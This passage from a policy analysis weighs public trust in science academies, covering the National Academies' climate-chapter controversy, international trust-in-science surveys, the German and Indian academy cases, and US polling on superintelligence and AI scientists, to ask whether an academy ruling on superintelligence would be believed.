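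Wentz had replied to Pielke before the emails came out, in a letter to the Wall Street Journal on 20 March 2026. She wrote that Burger had written none of the text, that the parts of the 2020 article reused in the chapter were scientific sections she and Horton had written, and that the chapter disclosed the reuse.

Pielke thinks that the emails "totally contradict" her. They do show that her letter left out an important fact, that Burger had edited a draft after the Center excluded him. But she denied that he wrote the text, and editing a colleague's draft is not always the same as writing it. Whether her denial holds depends on how much of his wording survived into the published chapter, and the emails Pielke quotes don't show that. Burger's role was not completely hidden. The Daily Signal's *How Left-Wing Climate Plaintiffs Have Hijacked the Federal Judiciary*, although hostile to the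 authors, notes that they thanked him in print for "insights and helpful feedback".

The overlap with the 2020 article doesn't prove that Burger wrote the new chapter, because Wentz and Horton also co-wrote the article and were reusing their old work. Pielke found that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme events came from the article, either word for word or lightly changed. The Oversight Project, a conservative group, ran the whole chapter through software and got figures of 23% and 33%, according to The Daily Signal.

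The peer review raises a separate problem. Mogensen's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* quotes a February statement in which Wentz and Horton told their critics that outside scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter extensively, and that it had met the same standards as every other chapter. But Wentz had suggested one of the reviewers, Michael Gerrard, a close colleague at the Sabin Center, though the others may well have been independent. Wiggins, who was in charge, saw the difficulty and also wanted a reviewer of his standing from elsewhere, but she approved him without having found one.

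The critics have therefore established a real failure. The National Academies offered the chapter to a lawyer with a stake in the lawsuits it would inform, and nobody made sure he stayed out after the Center excluded him. The emails don't show that the chapter's account of the climate is wrong. As Pielke acknowledges, the House staff also give few details of how the Academies' committee supervised the work.

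### The case against the 2025 report

Comer's evidence about the fast-track review is more mixed. He argues that the National Academies had decided the result before they began, citing a press release that he says announced the review and that called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". His footnotes date that release to 17 September 2025, the day the committee published its finished report, almost six weeks after the review began. The release was therefore reporting the review's conclusions and does not show that they were decided in advance.

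The emails to donors are better evidence. On 31 July 2025, a week before the review began, McNutt asked for money from an endowment named after Carol Cicerone and her husband Ralph, who had chaired the 2001 climate committee. She told Carol that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers", and that repealing the endangerment finding would end federal investment in cutting carbon dioxide. Carol agreed to a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction". McNutt did not sit on the committee, and her opinion of the Energy Department's panel may have been correct. But a skeptical voter who read the exchange would probably think both women expected a particular answer.

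Comer also quotes an internal memo that lists "the Courts" and Congress among the review's audiences, and takes this as a sign that the National Academies wanted to help people suing the government. It is at least as likely that the memo listed them because judges were bound to hear challenges to a repeal of this size, and because the Academies openly prefer studies that reach people who can act on them.

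Comer's best point concerns Inez Fung, a scientist. The Academies kept her off the committee because her earlier work raised potential concerns of bias, then chose her as a peer reviewer. A lower standard may be reasonable for reviewers, who only comment on a draft. Comer answers that scientists who had made similar public statements did sit on the committee, although the memo had promised to leave out people with strong public positions that might look political. The National Academies refuse to release documents that might explain these choices, arguing that they are privileged and protected by the First Amendment. Confidential discussion may help a committee to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Academies applied the rule evenly.

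On conflicts of interest, Comer cites comments from Government Accountability & Oversight, a private nonprofit that shares its initials with the federal auditor. The nonprofit has received $1.5 million since 2020 from a foundation set up by the chief executive of a leading coal producer, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute.

### The case for the defense

The Academies' defenders see these attacks as part of a campaign to protect fossil fuel companies from lawsuits, and there is good evidence that such a campaign exists. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes at least nine public records requests aimed at scientists on the panel writing the extreme weather report. Argus Insight, an opposition research firm that aides from Trump's first White House and a former Axios reporter founded in 2023, requested the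 emails of the chair and other members. Two people left the 15-person panel because of the scrutiny.

Hiar and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by a financial industry forum that put fossil fuel companies' possible losses at more than $100 billion in the most severe case. One later lawsuit, over a deadly heat wave, asks for more than $51.5 billion. Alice Hill, a former judge who worked on climate policy under Barack Obama, told them that the campaign's goal is "to keep attribution science out of court".

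The pressure on researchers goes beyond one panel. Politico counted more than 100 records requests at 19 public universities over five years, targeting at least 30 researchers, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute. More than half had come since November 2024.

Defenders also find the complaints about bias selective. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders* reports that members of Congress who accused the National Academies of bias had received large donations from fossil fuel interests. It also reports that three members of the Academies' panel had worked for the oil and gas industry. Sarah Reese, communications director of a congressional committee whose members had made the accusation, didn't respond when asked whether those three should have been disqualified.

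The Burger emails are no less authentic because of this. A coal company's ally can find a real fault, perhaps one that would have gone unnoticed if nobody had a motive to look. But the motive affects how much anyone can infer from the fault. The manual also has chapters on topics like eyewitness identification and artificial intelligence, and nobody seems to have searched their authors' emails, so the climate chapter may be unusually bad or may just be the only one anyone has investigated.

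### What federal money exposed

The National Academies contradicted the government in their 2025 report without using its money for the study. Paying for the report themselves did not protect them, because the threat that followed covered all their federal funds, including money for unrelated work. Their rules stop a sponsor from changing a report but can't stop a president from punishing the institution afterwards. Earlier disputes over climate had not included such a threat.

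The timing suggests that the threat contributed to the chapter's withdrawal, since the Academies had resisted the attorneys general for six months and then withdrew it within three weeks of Trump's post. But Shubin had replaced McNutt in the meantime, and he may have taken the complaints more seriously. The Academies did not mention Trump or money in their statement. There is no sign that they have withdrawn either of their other two climate reports.

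Private money has its own risks. The most embarrassing quotations Comer uses come from correspondence with a donor, and he complains that staff emailed news of the review to people at foundations that campaign against fossil fuels. If an academy ruled on superintelligence, the obvious private donors would include people who got rich from technology. The National Academies already give science writing awards named after Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy, which an opponent of a "safe" ruling would surely mention.

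### The cost of one flawed process

The National Academies describe the manual as a collection of individually authored chapters that a committee commissions and approves, so the chapter was not an academy ruling.

| | 2025 greenhouse gas report | Climate chapter in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A National Academies committee | Two authors whom a committee commissioned |
| Money | The Academies' own funds | The National Science Foundation and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation |
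| Time from start to publication | Six weeks | Three years |
| Strongest evidence of a flawed process | The donor emails and the choice of Fung as reviewer | Burger's edits after the Center had excluded him |

The slower publication had the more serious fault, so taking more time doesn't guarantee a careful process. According to the critic Stephen Heins, in *An Old Climate Lawyers’ Legacy*, Shubin has said that the chapter went through a different process from the Academies' ordinary reports. The distinction seems to have done the Academies little good, since Comer uses the chapter as evidence that the 2025 report was biased too, and House Republicans cited the chapter when they asked the White House to consider cutting off all federal funding for the Academies.

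Critics also used the chapter to attack work unrelated to climate. After the Center removed the chapter, lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) told judges that the whole manual was "tainted" and should be read cautiously, if at all. Conservative groups demanded an ethics inquiry into Justice Elena Kagan, who had written the foreword. She told lawmakers in July that she hadn't read the climate chapter.

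McNutt's public defense probably increased the damage. Her description of the formal stages of review may have been accurate, but she vouched for the process months before the Academies commissioned an independent check of it. Pielke could then contrast her letter with the emails and with the authorship standards she had helped write in 2018. An academy that ruled on superintelligence could expect critics to search its emails just as closely, whichever way it ruled.

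### What the dispute can't reveal about public belief

Politicians, lawyers, lobbyists and scientists fought this dispute, and nobody has shown that it changed voters' minds about the National Academies. Many voters probably never heard of the chapter. Annenberg's question setting the National Academy of Sciences against the EPA dates from February 2026, five months before Trump's post, so it can't measure the effect of the later attacks.

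Even a later poll would be hard to interpret. If it showed that Republicans' trust in the Academy had fallen, the average would mix people who had read about Burger with people who had only heard the president call the Academy fraudulent. The poll would also reflect opinions about climate change that Republicans and Democrats had formed long before the manual appeared.

A pollster could ask the same people about the Academy before and after the process review's findings come out, and also ask whether they had heard of the findings. If the reviewers find serious fault and the Academy accepts it, the answers would show whether admitting a mistake wins back any of the people who had lost trust, or only makes others aware of the mistake.

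## How far do publics outside the United States trust scientists and academies?

The dispute over the judges' manual took place in one country, but a prohibition on superintelligence would have to hold wherever companies can build it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not specify whose scientists must agree. Each public's trust in its own scientists would matter if every government waited for its own academy, and if one academy ruled first, it would also matter whether people elsewhere believed it.

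### A survey of 68 countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), which reports an online survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. The countries surveyed hold 79% of the world's population. Participants answered twelve questions about four qualities of scientists: competence, integrity, concern for other people's welfare, and openness to other people's views. The researchers combined the answers into a trust score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

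Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country scored below the midpoint of 3. Scientists scored highest on competence, at 4.02, and lowest on openness, at 3.33. Of the people surveyed, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to others' views. These qualities rank in much the same order in American polls.

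Egypt had the highest trust score, 4.30, followed by India (4.26), Nigeria (3.98) and Kenya (3.95), according to Polytechnique Insights' *Who trusts science?*. Russia and Ethiopia (both 3.23), Bolivia (3.22), Kazakhstan (3.13) and Albania (3.05) had the lowest. The United States ranked 12th and the UK 15th (University of Bath, *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*). Germany ranked 44th, just below the average (University of Bonn, *Global study shows that people trust scientists*, 2025).

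A country's average reveals little about the conflict within it. The United States ranked above Sweden, Denmark and Germany, even though its two parties were already at least 25 points apart on Pew's measure of confidence in scientists.

The ranking is also inexact. Cologna and colleagues tested whether their questions worked the same way in every country. Answers to the twelve questions grouped into the same four qualities in each country, but the same score did not necessarily represent the same amount of trust. Some of the gap between Egypt and Germany may therefore come from translation, or from how readily people in each country choose the top of a scale.

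India, Nigeria and Kenya took three of the top four places, but the researchers also surveyed people there in English or French instead of the most widely spoken language, and so probably reached too many educated people. This may not have raised the scores much, because they did the same in Ethiopia, which came near the bottom, and in most countries people with degrees trusted scientists little or no more than others did.

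The Wellcome Global Monitor, the other large international survey, found less trust in Africa. In 2025 only 21% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a lot of trust in science, and the share had fallen in each wave since 2018, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Das Vertrauen in die Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit* (2026). In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 22% had no trust at all. The two surveys asked different questions in different years, and the 68-country survey excluded people without internet access, so its high scores for poorer countries are its least certain result.

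### Where politics predicts trust

Cologna and colleagues asked people to place themselves on two political scales, one from left to right and one from liberal to conservative. Across all the countries, conservatives trusted scientists slightly less than liberals did, while people on the right trusted them very slightly more than people on the left. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but trust did not differ between left and right.

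In most countries, the researchers found no credible link between political orientation and trust in scientists. This was true in 41 countries on the left–right scale and in 48 on the liberal–conservative scale. The samples averaged about 1,000 people per country, which could be too few to detect a weak link but would probably have revealed a divide as wide as the American one. Right-leaning or conservative people trusted scientists less in several countries in Europe and North America, while right-leaning people trusted them more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa.

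The researchers suggest that this variation has less to do with ideology than with leaders. Right-wing parties may have encouraged their supporters to doubt scientists in some countries, and left-wing parties may have done so in others. The researchers did not test this, but one would expect it if party cues matter as much abroad as they seem to in the United States. If they are right, a party leader could create a partisan gap over a ruling on superintelligence even in a country that has no such gap today.

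Worldwide, 52% of respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking and 21% disagreed. In Germany, 60% wanted more involvement. Conservatives and people on the right were less keen, as Republicans are in the United States.

Süddeutsche Zeitung notes that people who trust their government usually trust science more, with the United States as the exception. In a typical country, then, the people who trust a government's endorsement of its academy's ruling would probably already be inclined to accept the ruling. Across countries, however, Cologna and colleagues found no credible correlation between average trust in government and average trust in scientists. They suspect that where people think politicians are corrupt, scientists look like an honest alternative, but their test was too weak to settle the question.

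### Newer figures for Britain, Germany and China

Trust in science has fallen in much of the world. The share of people with at least some trust in science was 77% in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung. Over the same years, the share who trusted scientists "a lot" rose from 34% to 43%, then fell to 32%, a steeper drop than for any other group surveyed, according to HealthStat.gr's *Γιατί η επιστήμη αντιμετωπίζει κρίση εμπιστοσύνης* (2026), a Greek report on the same data. Western and southern Europe were the only regions where trust was higher in 2025 than in 2018.

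Strong trust in science appears to have fallen sharply in Britain. In an April 2026 poll by Wellcome and More in Common, 34% of people trusted science strongly, down from 63% in 2020, though 84% had at least some trust. Springer (2026) reports these figures in *Kann man der Wissenschaft vertrauen?*, a column in a German science magazine, but doesn't say whether the earlier poll used the same method. The 2020 figure also dates from the height of the pandemic. But the King's College survey found that 63% of UK adults had high trust in scientists, so how low British trust appears depends heavily on the wording of the question.

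German polls differ almost as much. In the 2026 Wissenschaftsbarometer, a yearly survey by Wissenschaft im Dialog, which German research bodies set up to communicate with the public, 56% had high trust in research, according to taz's *Gerne befragt, aber wenig vertraut* (2026). In the Wellcome survey, 60% of Germans had strong trust in science in 2025, compared with 54% in 2018 and 67% during the pandemic. The polling firm forsa (2026) asked 4,025 adults in December 2025 how far they trusted 36 institutions, and 75% trusted "science (the universities)". Only doctors, the police and the constitutional court ranked higher.

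Miriam Nagels of Wissenschaft im Dialog told taz that trust in Germany has been stable for years, but her organization can't be quite sure of that because it replaced telephone interviews with an online panel in 2025. Wissenschaft im Dialog (2025) warns that this limits comparisons with earlier waves. People tend to give more polite answers to an interviewer than to a web page, so the switch could have hidden a real change. The Wellcome figures show a fall since the pandemic, though to a level above that of 2018.

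China scored close to the world average in the 68-country survey, according to Springer, but censorship makes this score hard to interpret. Respondents may fear that officials will see their answers, and so overstate their trust in anything close to the state. Even people who answer sincerely have formed their opinions from media that may never criticize the authorities or the scientists who work for them. Censorship does not push every score in the same direction. Russia, where the state also controls most news, ranked near the bottom, and Egypt, another authoritarian country, ranked at the top. China's score is therefore weak evidence of how people there would react to a ruling that the government wanted them to accept, and even weaker evidence of how they would react to one it opposed.

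### The Leopoldina and the German lockdown

Most of these polls measure trust in science or scientists, and forsa names only the universities, so how a foreign academy's own conclusions are received has to be judged from particular reports. Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, issued seven short statements on the pandemic between March and December 2020. The press was not especially impressed. One national newspaper found mostly platitudes in the April statement, and another commented that the researchers had attempted too much.

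The seventh, *Coronavirus pandemic* (2020), came out on 8 December, after infections had stayed high despite five weeks of partial restrictions. The academy wrote that a strict lockdown was "essential" from a scientific perspective. It proposed that from 14 December schools should stop requiring attendance and everyone who could work from home should do so. From 24 December until at least 10 January, all shops should close except those selling food, medicine or other necessities.

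The academy supported this with a mathematical model of how contact between people affects infections. In the spring lockdown, Germans had cut their contacts by about 63%, but in the autumn by only about 43%. According to the model, strict measures from 14 December would bring new cases below 50 a day per million people by January. The academy also pointed to Ireland, where a short, strict lockdown had brought infections down.

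The next day Angela Merkel, then the chancellor, endorsed the proposals in parliament, Carter reported in *Angela Merkel in favour of hard lockdown in Germany after Christmas*. She and the leaders of the German states then closed most shops from 16 December, eight days earlier than the academy had suggested. The statement was not the only reason, because infections and deaths were rising and Merkel had wanted tighter rules for some time. Still, governments have rarely acted so fast on an academy's advice.

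Some critics objected to how Merkel used the document. An essay published by AIER, an American free-market institute, described her justifying the lockdown "with this document in her hands" and invoking gravity, the speed of light and the Enlightenment. Although AIER opposed lockdowns, the comparison with gravity is open to objection. Science can predict how objects fall and estimate how many infections closing shops prevents, but it can't determine whether preventing them is worth bankrupting shopkeepers or leaving people lonely at Christmas.

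The academy had blurred the same line. Its statement acknowledged social and economic costs and argued that a short, hard lockdown would cost less than months of half measures, but it did not estimate the costs of either approach. "Essential from a scientific perspective" therefore included a judgment about costs as well as a prediction about the virus. The National Academies had been more careful in 2001, when they declined to name a safe level of greenhouse gases.

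The Leopoldina was also not wholly separate from the government it advised. The German text, *Coronavirus-Pandemie* (2020), lists 34 contributors, including virologists, economists, ethicists and a theologian. One was Lothar Wieler, head of the Robert Koch Institute, the federal government's public health agency. His expertise was an obvious reason to include him, but a suspicious voter could conclude that the government had helped write the advice it then followed.

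### Did the lockdown split German opinion by party?

The statement had no visible effect on Germans' trust as a whole. Four years later, trust in science had fallen from its 2020 peak but was still above its pre-pandemic level, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen vertrauen der Wissenschaft*, a report on the 2024 Wissenschaftsbarometer survey. Most respondents thought politics and business had too much influence on science, and almost half thought politicians should listen to researchers more often.

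In the 2024 results, almost two-thirds of Germans trusted what researchers said about climate change and renewable energy. The main exception was supporters of the AfD, a far-right party that campaigned against pandemic restrictions. The parties already disagreed about climate and energy before 2020, so the lockdown can't be the only cause of this gap in trust, and may not be a cause at all.

Interest in science does not explain the party differences in trust either. In July 2025 Wissenschaft im Dialog found that 42% of AfD supporters had a great or very great interest in science and research, compared with 43% of supporters of the center-left SPD and 70% of Green supporters. The AfD result is consistent with people following science but disputing some of its conclusions. The taz report on the 2026 wave mentions no serious change in general attitudes and gives no figures by party.

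Germany has several parties, and an academy there seldom faces two equal camps. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Wissenschaftskommunikation und Polarisierung* notes that studies have repeatedly found no split of German society into two hostile camps across all issues, though many people perceive one. If supporters of one party rejected an academy's ruling on superintelligence, a large majority of Germans could therefore still believe it, whereas the same loss in a two-party country would leave about half the public.

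### India's six academies and the aubergine

In India an academy report had the opposite fate. Early in 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, stopped the introduction of Bt brinjal, an aubergine engineered to resist insects. It would have been the country's first genetically modified food crop. According to *Indian science academies rebuked in Bt brinjal debate*, his moratorium was to last until both the public and scientists were convinced that the plant was safe to grow and eat. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets nearly the same two conditions for developing superintelligence.

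Ramesh then asked six national academies to assess such crops. According to the Indian Academy of Sciences' *Inter-Academy report on GM crops* (2010), they told him in September that the available evidence showed Bt brinjal was safe to eat, that its effects on the environment were negligible, and that the government could release it to particular farmers in certain states.

Within days, readers noticed that parts of the text were not the academies' own. Nature's *Indian academies' GM crop report slammed* (2010) traced several lines to two reports by Anand Kumar, a government plant scientist who advocated genetically modified crops. Inter Press Service (2010) said the source was a paper funded by the American seed company Monsanto, while Down To Earth's *How competent is Indian science?* traced passages to a government newsletter. Kumar may have published similar passages in more than one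 place, which would reconcile some of these accounts. The report also contained no references, so readers could not check what evidence the academies had relied on.

The leading academy apologized, but Ramesh rejected the report, saying that it "lacked scientific rigour". The academies issued a new version in December. In their *Covering note for inter-academy report on GM crops* (2010), they explained that they had rewritten the section on Bt brinjal and added more than a hundred references, but that their main conclusions had not changed. They said they had meant the first version only for limited circulation. The moratorium remained in place for more than a decade after the new version.

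The copying has no bearing on whether the plant is safe, and the academies may well have been right about it. But the copied lines came from an advocate, which was especially damaging because the report was meant to show that neutral scientists agreed. As with the climate chapter in the American judges' manual, a fault in a small part of the work gave opponents a reason to dismiss all of it.

The case is also a reason not to rely on surveys of trust. India ranked second among the 68 countries. The survey took place twelve years after the report, and many Indians may have trusted scientists less in 2010, but a general lack of trust in scientists is probably not why the ruling failed. Ramesh could set it aside because he had set the conditions, could judge whether the academies had met them, and had a respectable reason to say no. Having six academies sign the report did not help either.

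### Would a ruling cross a border?

None of these results concerns trust in another country's scientists. Cologna and colleagues asked people about scientists in general, so India's high score doesn't mean that Indians would accept a ruling by the American National Academies. The evidence on this point is indirect, so much of what follows is an inference from how people treat experts in their own country.

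Most people would probably still consider a foreign academy competent, as they do scientists almost everywhere, but they would be more likely to doubt its motives. Britons in the King's College survey trusted scientists mainly when they felt that scientists were on the side of people like them, and few voters would assume that of an academy in a rival country. The American and Chinese governments could also each give a reason to doubt the other's academy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the National Academies depend largely on money from federal agencies.

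Bayes' rule shows how much a suspicion of motives can cost. Suppose an American senator thinks there is an even chance that developers can't yet build superintelligence safely. He believes that the National Academies would say "unsafe" nine times in ten if that were true and one time in ten if it were not, so their "unsafe" ruling would raise his estimate to 90%. He thinks the Chinese academy would also say "unsafe" nine times in ten if it were true. But he suspects that it would say so seven times in ten even if it were false, because Beijing would like American companies to stop. After a Chinese ruling, his estimate would be only

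0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56.

If China had already halted its own companies, the senator would have less reason to suspect a trick. If he then put the chance of a false "unsafe" ruling at two in ten, the same ruling would raise his confidence in its conclusion to 82%. These numbers are invented, but in general a foreign academy is most believable when its conclusion goes against its own country's interests. A Chinese official would judge American rulings the same way, and would probably distrust a "safe" ruling from the National Academies if American companies were ahead and eager to continue.

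Any connection with the armed forces could further reduce trust. People in the 68-country survey who thought that scientists gave too much priority to military technology trusted scientists less. Average ratings of how much priority it deserves ranged from 1.88 out of 5 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If governments came to treat superintelligence as a weapon, an academy that advised its own defense ministry might lose some trust at home and much more abroad.

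Foreign experts can still be useful to people who already agree with them. While attacking the Indian academies, Down To Earth also reported that an American expert had found the approval of Bt brinjal deeply flawed. Politicians who disliked their own academy's ruling on superintelligence could similarly look abroad for one they preferred.

An academy willing to contradict its own government might gain some credibility in other countries. A reader in Shanghai who knew that the National Academies had opposed President Trump on climate change would have reason to think they were independent of the White House. But Chinese censors would partly determine whether she learned of that opposition, or of the academies' ruling on superintelligence.

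## Whom do people trust to judge AI, and has AI become a party issue?

Polls on trust in scientists rarely cover AI, and few AI polls ask about science academies. But pollsters have asked Americans whether anyone should build superintelligence, who should decide, and whose advice on its safety they trust. The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and the newest polls were taken in the weeks around a national election in which AI was a campaign subject.

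### What the 64% chose

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most detailed American poll on superintelligence and released it with its Statement. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

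The Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), describes the 64% in two ways. In one place, they want superhuman AI to wait until it is proven safe, or never to exist. In another, "scientific agreement" replaces proof. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% combines 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who said developers should go ahead only after confirmation that they could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette's wording of the second answer doesn't mention scientists or say who would do the confirming.

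Only the 34% who were waiting for proof asked for something an academy's "safe" ruling could supply. Another 16% already wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and 16% held an ambiguous position. If all of the 34% believed the academy, support for development would reach 34 + 16 = 50%. If only half did, it would be 33%. Even if everyone in the ambiguous group joined the 50%, about a third of the public would still be opposed or unsure. People who say "never" to a pollster can change their minds, but on these figures, an academy that persuaded everyone waiting for proof would still fall short of what most people would call strong public buy-in.

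Party made little difference to the 64%, whom Bryson Gillette found "ideologically comparable to adults overall". Of the 16% who wanted to go ahead, 47% were Republicans. Knowledge made more difference, with 72% of those who knew the most about what AI can already do opposing development under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who knew the least.

The sponsor campaigns for a prohibition, so the result needs an independent check. An older poll found a similar number, but its sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also favors caution. It polled 1,118 Americans in September 2023, and 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

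### How wording changes the answer

News organizations have mostly asked about AI in general, and people's answers to those questions are less severe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September 2026. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

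Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey that asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development. A person could give the majority answer in both this survey and the CBS one, since she may want her country to be both ahead and careful. Senators could quote the CBS survey to oppose a prohibition or the Fox survey to support one.

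Questions about human survival show the effect of wording even more clearly.

| Date | What people agreed with | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | – | about 75 | about 75 |
| March 2025 | Concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race | 37 | – | – |
| April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 56 | 60 | 53 |
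| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33 | 40 | 24 |

The 2023 figures are from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), and the Future of Life Institute cites the March 2025 poll. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe their April 2025 survey in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The newest poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, appears in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

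The figures in the column fall by half over three years, probably because the questions got harder to agree with rather than because people became less afraid. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity, but probably wouldn't call the risk high. She might still want a prohibition, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

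Poll results also depend on whether people can give a middle answer. In the summer of 2026, AP-NORC found that 52% expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade, 14% expected more good than harm, and about a third chose neither. In the ABC poll, almost everyone took a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that many people without a firm view lean toward optimism when they have to choose.

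### Scientists lead when they are on the list

Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how anyone develops superhuman AI. International scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations were the top three answers, ahead of the companies building the technology. The institute says about half of adults chose one of the two scientific answers. For guidance on AI safety, people most trusted AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies and researchers at nonprofits.

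One in five trusted nobody for such guidance, with higher shares among conservatives and rural people (29% each) and Republican women (31%). The overall share is similar to the 20% in Annenberg's climate question who would accept neither the National Academy of Sciences nor the EPA, and an academy would have the same trouble reaching people who trust nobody on AI.

Fox offered voters a different list in December 2025. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Fox doesn't report any scientific body among the answers. Both results can be right, because scientists' lead depends on someone naming them as an option, and nobody may do that in a political campaign.

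The industry's first place in that poll is also weak evidence that voters trust it. In the 2023 poll that Axios reported, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, in which 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to put enough priority on safety. Voters who choose the industry may trust the alternatives even less. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

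Americans' preference for international scientists may be shallow too. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

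Across the seven countries, proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. People in most of the countries preferred international rules, but Chinese participants preferred national ones and Americans showed no clear preference. Left–right ideology did not affect what people chose. The experiment was about who makes rules, not who judges evidence, and it did not include scientific bodies. Even so, an American might name an international scientific body as the right judge and not mind much if the US government ignored it.

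### AI scientists have a worse reputation and a less partisan one

An academy would have to appoint people who understand AI, and the public thinks less of AI scientists than of scientists in general. The best evidence is *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which uses the thirteen questions in the Annenberg team's five-factor measure. Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national panel about AI scientists and about scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people), and compared the answers with those about climate scientists from November 2023. Answers ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favorable.

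| Quality, February 2025 | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Get their mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |

AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences in both years, and their overall rating did not improve over the year, even though more people had begun to use AI. People doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence. The same is true of scientists generally, but the gap is wider for AI scientists.

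Walter and colleagues sorted people by ideology, not party. Ideology explained much less about ratings of AI scientists than about ratings of climate scientists or scientists in general. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, but 0.48 for AI scientists in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general in 2025, and 2% for AI scientists. The researchers concluded that AI had not been politicized in the United States, "at least yet".

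The ideological gap in trust seems to be small for AI scientists because liberals trust them less than other scientists, while conservatives trust both about equally. Averaged over the thirteen questions, AI scientists scored 2.97 in 2025 and scientists in general 3.30. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists, so liberals must have marked AI scientists down by 0.57 more than conservatives did. If the two groups are about the same size, with moderates in between, liberals rated AI scientists roughly 0.6 lower than other scientists, and conservatives only about 0.05 lower.

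Conservatives have not singled out AI experts as an enemy, as many have done with climate scientists, so they could be willing to consider an academy's ruling on AI even if they would not consider a climate report. But the liberals who are an academy's most reliable supporters might withhold some support if the committee looked like a group of AI developers. AI scientists' low score on unintended consequences would also hurt the credibility of a "safe" ruling more than that of an "unsafe" one.

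Respondents may have pictured company researchers when they rated "AI scientists", which would explain why university researchers still topped Bryson Gillette's list. An academy could mix AI specialists with scientists from other fields, whom the public rates higher. The newest ratings date from February 2025, before most of the political events that could have changed them.

### Party cues in 2025 and 2026

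Neither party had a settled position in 2025. Many AI firms wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Senate Republicans considered one that summer. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed it, as Eichen and colleagues recount, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. When Republicans tried again in December, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a position, according to Common Dreams. Steve Bannon signed the Statement. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had state agencies work with the Future of Life Institute to protect families from harmful AI applications.

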